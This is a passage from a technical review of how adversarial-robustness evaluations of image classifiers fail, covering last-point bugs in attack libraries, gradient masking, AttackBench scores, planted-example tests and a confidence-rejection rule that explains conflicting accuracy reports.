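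Combining attacks can make up for some of these failures. Keeping the better of the two APGD results for each image would leave at most 3% accuracy on defensive distillation, the ensemble, the detector and the rejection-class model. For the other three defences, both APGD runs had the same flaw, either failing to average over the noise or failing to attack the complete model. Repairing such a flaw is better than adding more attacks that share it.

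Whenever an attack in the table left accuracy much higher than the repaired attack did, it triggered at least one indicator. This is encouraging, but six of the seven defences were chosen because earlier work had shown that their tests were wrong, and the thresholds were set on the same nine models. The rejection-class model is better evidence, because nobody had broken it before and four of the paper's authors had helped to design it.

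The indicators also worked outside image classification. An attack on a Windows malware detector triggered three of them, while attacks on an Android malware detector and a speech classifier triggered none. The Android detector's accuracy was 58% when the attack could add five objects to an app and 0% when it could add 25. The detector is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and can't misdirect the attack.

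### What a firing or silent indicator proves

An indicator can fire without showing how far off the result is. Pintor and colleagues ran both versions of APGD on six further published defences. The unconstrained check fired on two to five of the ten images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth, the confidence-calibrated model, on which studies disagree. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, but they didn't repair the attacks to see whether the accuracies would fall.

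An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search effectively when confined to within 8/255 of it. APGD also bases its step size on the budget, so removing the budget changes how it searches. For the five models other than the confidence-calibrated one, the indicator is a reason to try other attacks, but weak evidence that the reported accuracy is badly wrong.

Pintor and colleagues warn that even when no indicator fires, a stronger attack might still lower the accuracy, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs. In the earlier two-pixel example, FMN returns 1.0 instead of 0.6, yet none of the six indicators would fire, because the gradients are available and smooth, and the attack converges and finds an error.

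### Errors in attack code

Silent success, in which an attack finds a point that fools the model but doesn't return it, is often caused by a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found such an error in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The code returned the last point of the search even when only an earlier point had fooled the model.

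On the k-winners-take-all model, this happened for 23 of the 100 images. Returning the best point would have lowered accuracy from 67% to 44% without any other change to the attack.

The error can also inflate distances when an analyst searches over budgets. On the image from the first section, an attack succeeds only at 5.3/255 or more, so the search should return 5.3125/255. If the run at 8/255 finds a misclassified point but ends on a correctly classified one, the search records a failure, doubles the budget to 16/255, and tries no more budgets below 8/255. After ten runs it returns 8.25/255, which is 55% too large.

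Crashes are easier to notice, unless a script skips the affected images and carries on. Cinà and colleagues describe three:

- The original code for BB (the Brendel–Bethge attack) crashes if its starting step fails to produce an error for every image in a batch.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection step.

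Processing images in batches makes the BB crash much more likely. If the starting step fails independently on 1% of images, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one failure.

Foolbox's version of BB did run in AttackBench, but it found errors on only 38% to 43% of the CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm. Under ℓ2 it averaged 624 forward passes but only 36 backward passes per image, which suggests that many runs barely got past the search for a starting point. BB did much better in the FMN paper, so the low success rate is probably due more to this code or its settings than to the method.

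Sometimes the cause of a silent failure remains unknown. *Poor performance of ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch on a simple model and dataset*, a bug report by Tuyki, a user of ART 1.19.0, describes a PGD attack that raised the loss only about half the time, although a plain version with the same settings always raised it. ART gave no error message. The script defines a network with one output but tells ART to expect two classes. This mismatch could explain the result, but the report contains no diagnosis.

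### Recovering the best point

An analyst can correct last-point errors without editing the attack, by placing a wrapper around the model. The wrapper is a piece of code that passes each image on to the model and keeps a record of the results. AttackBench uses one for every attack. For a minimum-norm result, the wrapper needs the original image and its true label, and it does the following at each forward pass:

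1. Run the model on the image that the attack has supplied.
2. If the prediction is wrong, measure the distance from the original.
3. If this distance is the smallest so far, save the image.

Suppose an attack visits points at distances 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and the model misclassifies all but the last. An attack that mistakenly returns its last point will return the image at 0.6, which is not adversarial, while AttackBench's wrapper has saved the one at 0.65. AttackBench stores both the returned distance and the best one, so comparing them shows which images the error affected.

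The wrapper can only save images that the attack runs through the model. At each step, the PGD code in Torchattacks computes the gradient at the current image and then updates the image. It returns the final image without running it through the model. The wrapper therefore misses only the returned image, which needs one more forward pass. The wrapper should also ignore any image with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

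Foolbox's old release notes, reproduced on PyUp, include a warning that small rounding differences between runs can change a model's prediction very close to the decision boundary, even if the model has no deliberate randomness. A few results of a minimum-norm attack may therefore fail a later check even though the search worked properly.

Some attack code keeps the point with the highest loss, as ARES, another robustness library, does by default. This is better than returning the last point, but the point with the highest cross-entropy isn't always misclassified. With four classes, a point that gives the true class 40% and the others 20% each is classified correctly with a loss of 0.92, while a point that gives the true class 45% and one other class 55% is misclassified with a lower loss of 0.80.

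The wrapper keeps last-point errors out of AttackBench's scores, so an analyst who calls the same library directly may get worse results than those in the benchmark.

At least one of the four libraries still had the error in July 2026. The PGD code in Torchattacks' online documentation returned the last point and kept no record of earlier ones. Foolbox lists settings for PGD's step size, number of steps and random start, but none for returning the best point, though the code may keep it anyway. Early versions of Foolbox guaranteed that every image they returned as adversarial had fooled the model. A wrapper that saves misclassified inputs can directly test the installed version of ART, CleverHans or any other library. If the wrapper has saved a misclassified version of an image for which the attack returned none, the code is discarding results.

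## How can one tell when misleading gradients have inflated the distances?

A correctly implemented attack can find an adversarial example for every image and still return distances that are several times too large. This happens when closer adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them, a property called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Designers often introduce it by accident while trying to make a model more robust.

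### How masking enlarges a distance

Searching in the wrong direction can greatly inflate the distance an attack finds. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image. A search that moves in a straight line at an angle θ to the shortest path meets the boundary at distance d / cos θ. For a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is typically about 1/√3072, or 1/55. If d is 0.1, a search in a random direction that leads towards the boundary typically meets it at about 5.5, so the attack succeeds but its distance is about 55 times too large.

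When a model's outputs saturate, the cross-entropy gradient becomes tiny or zero, which can leave an attack with nothing better than a random direction. Strong random noise may move the search out of the flat region to a misclassified point, but the distance to that point then depends largely on the noise. Outputs can also saturate by becoming equal. Pintor and colleagues found that a defence with a rejection class tended to produce almost identical scores. The difference of logits ratio then divides by a number close to zero, which weakened the attack that used it.

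Other models contain a part with no useful derivative, such as a step that rounds pixel values. An analyst may attack a copy of the model without that part. Suppose the copy errs at a distance of 0.30, and the full model errs only at 0.36 in the same direction. Then 0.36 is a valid upper bound on the full model's minimum distance, but the full model may also err at 0.20 in a direction that the attack did not find using the copy's gradients.

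If the model behaves randomly, every pass gives a different gradient. Suppose the random part of the gradient is perpendicular to the useful part and ten times as long. Following a single gradient then gives a distance about ten times too large. Averaging 100 independent gradients shrinks the random part to the length of the useful part, so the distance is only 41% too large. An attack with many small steps does some of this averaging without extra passes. Randomness can also make a returned distance too small, through the chance errors described earlier.

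The last mechanism is a jagged loss surface. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest and make the logits jump, but the gradient gives only the slope between jumps.

Suppose a margin starts at 1.0, falls with a slope of 0.1, and also drops by 0.2 at every 0.1 of distance. The fifth drop, at a distance of 0.5, takes the margin below zero, and the model errs. The gradient at the image reflects only the slope, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at 1.0/0.1 = 10, which is 20 times too far. DeepFool takes the whole step at once. If the model also errs at 10, DeepFool stops and returns 10.

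FMN makes the same first estimate, but after the first misclassification it shrinks the radius according to the model's predictions. If each step shrinks the radius by 5%, the radius falls from 10 to 0.5 in about 60 steps. DDN doesn't make this estimate, because its radius starts near 1 regardless of the slope.

### The k-winners-take-all network in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues' ℓ2 results for a real k-winners-take-all network show how large the effect can be. The table compares them with results for the adversarially trained network.

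| Attack | Success rate | Score | Estimated distance, as a multiple of the per-sample minimum | Score on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 100% | 95.8 | 1.3 | 95.7 |
| FMN (original) | 100% | 83.7 | 2.3 | 96.4 |
| DDN | 100% | 83.2 | 2.4 | 96.6 |
| Fast gradient method (Foolbox) | 99.1% | 38.6 | 6.0 | 35.9 |
| ALMA | 100% | 37.6 | 6.1 | 98.4 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 98.2% | 1.2 | at least 9 | 95.6 |
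| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 100% | 0.9 | at least 9 | 50.0 |

The estimated multiples compare average distances and depend on the straight-line explanation for AttackBench's odd scores. On this network, an APGD run that found no adversarial examples scored 56.1, which would make the cut-off ε₀ about 9.2 times the average per-sample minimum. If an attack's score is s as a fraction, its average distance is then 1 + 8.2 × (1 − s) times that minimum. Distances beyond ε₀ count as ε₀, so the true multiples for FAB and DeepFool could be much higher.

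FAB's failure is clear even without this estimate. Each image on which FAB returned a distance below half of ε₀ would contribute more than half of ε₀ to its score, while the whole pool contributes at most ε₀ per image. With a score of 1.2, FAB can have returned such a distance on at most 2.4% of images.

The success rates don't show any of this because they don't measure distance. DeepFool and APGD both succeed on every image, although DeepFool's distances are on average about seven times as large as APGD's by the estimate above. The success rate also counts as successes the 34.5% of images that this network misclassifies before any attack.

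Misleading gradients affect DeepFool and FAB most because both use the local slope to set how far they move. Three libraries' versions of DeepFool all score between 0.8 and 1.2 on this network, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to be the cause. FAB and DeepFool also score below 1 under ℓ∞.

The fast gradient method moves once along the gradient at the image, and AttackBench finds the length of that step by trying different budgets and checking the predictions. This simple attack scores 38.6, so the gradient at the image carries some information about direction, and much of the poor performance of DeepFool and FAB probably comes from the step lengths they calculate. The comparison isn't exact, since the attacks use different losses and FAB computes many more gradients.

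Two details don't fit this explanation neatly. ALMA also does badly, even though it doesn't extrapolate a slope. Its penalty weight reacts to every prediction, so predictions that flip from one step to the next may destabilize it, but AttackBench doesn't test this. FAB made only about 620 backward passes per image on this network, compared with about 1,620 on the others, so some of its runs may have ended early for a reason the paper doesn't give.

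Gradient masking doesn't always hurt the same attacks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compared three attacks on a defence that restricts a network's hidden features. The network kept 32.32% accuracy under PGD and 8.16% under APGD, but only 0.71% under FAB. An analyst therefore can't guard against masking by dropping FAB from the pool.

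### Comparing attacks

The easiest check is to compare the distances that different attacks return for the same image. On the adversarially trained network, APGD, FMN, DDN, ALMA and FAB all score within three points of each other. On the k-winners-take-all network, their scores range from 1.2 to 95.8. A spread this wide shows that at least one attack has failed, but a faulty library version can produce the same pattern. Running the same code on an ordinary network helps to separate the two causes. If the attack does well there, the problem is more likely to be the new model than the code. The check cannot detect a failure that all the attacks share.

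A gradient-free attack provides a more independent comparison. It uses only the model's predictions or scores, so it has less information than a good gradient-based attack and should normally return larger distances. If its distances are smaller on many images, the gradients are probably misleading. Schott and colleagues found this on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where the Boundary Attack's median distance was less than half that of the best gradient-based attack.

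Croce and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic warning for AutoAttack. The warning appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. When they introduced it, it flagged only one model on their leaderboard, a k-winners-take-all network whose accuracy Square Attack lowered by more than ten points.

Pintor and colleagues object that the warning won't catch every flawed test, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. If Square Attack fails too, no warning appears. The warning also covers only one perturbation budget. For distances, an analyst would count the images on which the gradient-free attack found a closer adversarial example, and measure how much closer it was. Small improvements on a few images are normal even without gradient masking, because any gradient-based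 search can settle in a local minimum.

### Checking the returned point

Bisection on the line between the adversarial example and the original image tests whether an attack has overshot. In the staircase example, DeepFool returned a distance of 10. Ten more forward passes, at 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, reduce it to 0.508.

A large drop like this shows that the attack failed to find the nearest error even in its own direction. The shorter distance is also a valid upper bound, so it can replace the attack's result. However, bisection can't correct a wrong direction. In the two-pixel example, where FMN returned 1.0 and the true distance was 0.6, every point on the line back to the original is classified correctly, so the result stays at 1.0. On a jagged surface, the line may also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings.

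Restarting one attack from another's solution can reveal that the first attack was led in the wrong direction. In the two-pixel example, if FMN starts from FAB's result, it begins in the closer class and can return a distance of 0.6. This would show that FMN can refine a good solution but couldn't find it from the original image. The analyst should restart each attack from the other's solution, since either may have ended in the worse place. The check can't detect the problem if both solutions lie in the same misclassified region and a closer region exists elsewhere. It also needs attacks that accept a starting point.

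### Giving the search more computation

If more steps or restarts keep lowering the distances, the earlier results were too large and the latest ones may be too. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, give an example for fixed budgets. They attacked two networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with seven attacks and 84 restarts in total. Combining all the restarts raised the error from 52.1% for the best single restart to 56.0% on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and from 23.6% to 39.1% on their own network.

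One restart was therefore nearly enough for the first network but far from enough for the second. Similarly, 200 steps were enough against adversarial training, but the new network needed up to 1,000.

Results that stop improving are much weaker evidence, because a zero gradient or restarts too close to the original input can stall every run in the same way.

### Replacing the gradients

The analyst can also repeat the attack with one of the remedies described earlier, either BPDA for a part without a derivative or a loss averaged over random points for a random or jagged model. Both come from papers that Anish Athalye and co-authors published in 2018. If the new gradients lead to smaller distances, the old ones were misleading. The new gradients only guide the search, so the analyst still has to confirm each error on the unmodified model.

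The amount of smoothing has to suit the distance being measured. To repair the attack on their k-winners-take-all network, Pintor and colleagues averaged over random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per value. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise typically has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. That is reasonable for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes of the same size. But if an image's ℓ2 distance is 0.2, the average is taken over points that are typically almost nine times that far from the image.

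Noise with an ℓ2 size of 0.2 has a standard deviation of only 0.0036, or about one level on the usual 256-level scale. Several noise levels are worth trying, because too little smoothing leaves the surface jagged and too much hides the nearest error. If none of them helps, the original gradients may still have been misleading.

### Planting a known adversarial example

All of these checks need some attack to find a closer error. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this by building a model in which they know that an adversarial example exists. For each test image and a budget ε, the procedure is:

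1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and one or more points at exactly distance ε.
2. Run these points and the original image through the network up to its second-to-last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train it to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the points at distance ε in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
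4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Attack the modified network with the method under test.

Every point at distance ε is now an adversarial example for the original image, so a sound attack should find one within ε. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%.

The difficulty of the test depends on the new layer, with more inner points making it harder and more planted points making it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. Easing the test favours the attack, so they also run a random search with about as many tries. If random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy to be informative.

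Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on 13 published defences, all with ℓ∞ claims, and 11 of the attacks failed. Two of these 11 defences had not been broken before. On the first, the attack scored 0.04. The attack's code had let the network's normalisation layers keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

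The second defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so it needs two tests. In one, the planted example escapes the detector. In the other, the detector flags it, and the attack has to find a flagged example. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

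The two attacks that wrongly passed show what the test can miss. One was sound, but its users had called it incorrectly. It moved images away from the predicted class, not from the true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this bug because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly, so the two classes are the same. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

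A test with only two classes also can't reveal when an attack searches toward the wrong one of several classes, as FMN does in the two-pixel example. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. For four of the 13 defences, even the improved attack scored below 95% on the test, although it had lowered accuracy substantially.

The same construction could test distances directly. Suppose a minimum-norm attack returns a distance of 0.50 for an image. The analyst modifies the network to plant an adversarial example at 0.45, then reruns the attack. If the attack again returns 0.50 or more, it has missed the planted example, so its first result is poor evidence that the original network has no adversarial example at that distance. This use would need its own trials, because the published results cover only fixed budgets.

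### Is the accuracy 90% or 0%?

Two studies report very different accuracies for the CIFAR-10 network that Stutz and colleagues trained. Pintor and colleagues report 90% accuracy under APGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while Scionis and colleagues report 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The table lists these results alongside those of Stutz and colleagues, all as error rates.

| Test | Can the model reject inputs? | Error |
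|---|---|---|
| No attack | no | 10.1% |
| No attack | yes | 6.7% |
| The designers' attacks, budget 0.03 | yes | 68.4% |
| APGD with either of two losses, budget 8/255 | not stated | 10% |
| AutoAttack, budget 8/255 | no | 100% |

The 90% accuracy is about what the network achieves without any attack, so APGD broke practically none of the 100 test images. The choice of loss can't explain this, because AutoAttack starts with a run of APGD on the cross-entropy, one of the two losses that Pintor and colleagues used. That run takes about 200 queries, and AutoAttack used only 195 per image on average in the other study, so APGD must have broken nearly every image there.

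The most likely explanation is the rejection rule. Stutz and colleagues designed the network to reject any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unperturbed images it classifies correctly.

The training makes low-confidence errors almost inevitable. For an adversarial example at ℓ∞ distance r from the image, with a training budget ε of 0.03, the target is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all ten classes. The true label's weight is

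λ = (1 − r/ε)¹⁰.

This weight is also the true class's lead over every other class. At a tenth of the budget, the lead is 0.35, with 41% for the true class and 6.5% for each of the others. At half the budget, it is only 0.001, so a tiny further change can make another class the highest, with a confidence just over 10%. This counts as an error if the network must classify every input, but the rejection rule would reject the input.

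If Pintor and colleagues counted rejected inputs as failed attacks, APGD was unlikely to succeed, because its losses are designed to produce a wrong prediction but not high confidence in it. This could also explain why their attack failed on all ten images they tried without any budget. Stutz and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network also gave low confidence far from real images, even when an attack started from random noise and was designed to raise the confidence.

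Pintor and colleagues took the network from its designers' repository but don't mention a rejection rule, so a different version of the model or a fault in the set-up could also be responsible. Only their code could show which it was. Either way, 90% is too high. Without rejection, AutoAttack found an error within the budget for every image. The designers' own attacks, most of which maximise the confidence of a wrong class, still produced 68.4% error with rejection, at a slightly smaller budget.

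The rule matters just as much for minimum distances. Without rejection, the network has the smallest average distance under every norm among the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues ranked. Its ℓ2 average is about a fortieth of that for C5, a model trained against ℓ2 attacks. Distances this small also fit the earlier finding that rounding to pixel levels made DDN do much worse on this network. With rejection, an attack has to reach a wrong class with enough confidence, which usually requires a larger perturbation. Anyone reporting a distance for such a model therefore needs to state which rule they applied.

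### When every attack fails together

Taking the smallest distance for each image corrects one attack's failure only if another attack in the pool succeeds on that image. Attacks that use the same misleading gradients often fail on the same images. The AutoAttack results for the k-winners-take-all network on RobustBench show how strong this overlap can be.

Square Attack with 30 restarts showed that at least 71.88% of the test images (79.28% − 7.40%) have an adversarial example within the budget. APGD with cross-entropy missed 45% of these images, and targeted APGD missed 35%. If the two attacks had missed images independently, both would have missed about 16% of them, and the model's accuracy against the two attacks combined would have been around 19%.

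Croce and colleagues report that Square Attack brought accuracy down to 18.50%, more than ten points lower than the gradient-based attacks did. Accuracy under the gradient-based attacks was therefore above 28.5%, even with FAB included. On at least 21% of all test images, all three gradient-based attacks failed although an adversarial example existed within the budget. Some overlap in failures is normal because certain images are harder for every attack, but here a gradient-free search found adversarial examples for those images.

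The optimality score compares each attack with the smallest distances found by any attack in the pool, so it can't detect a failure that all the attacks share. If every attack returns a distance three times too large on every image, they all score 100. AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks, so APGD's score of 95.8 on the k-winners-take-all network shows only that APGD came close to the best gradient-based result. The true distances may be smaller than the multiples in the first table imply.

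Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Giving the same attacks more queries may not help. But their method needs only a distance for each image, so an analyst can add gradient-free attacks without changing how it combines the results.

RobustBench avoids part of the problem by excluding models that generally have zero gradients, use randomness in the forward pass, or run an optimisation loop for every prediction. The k-winners-take-all network did none of these, so Croce and colleagues still needed the warning.
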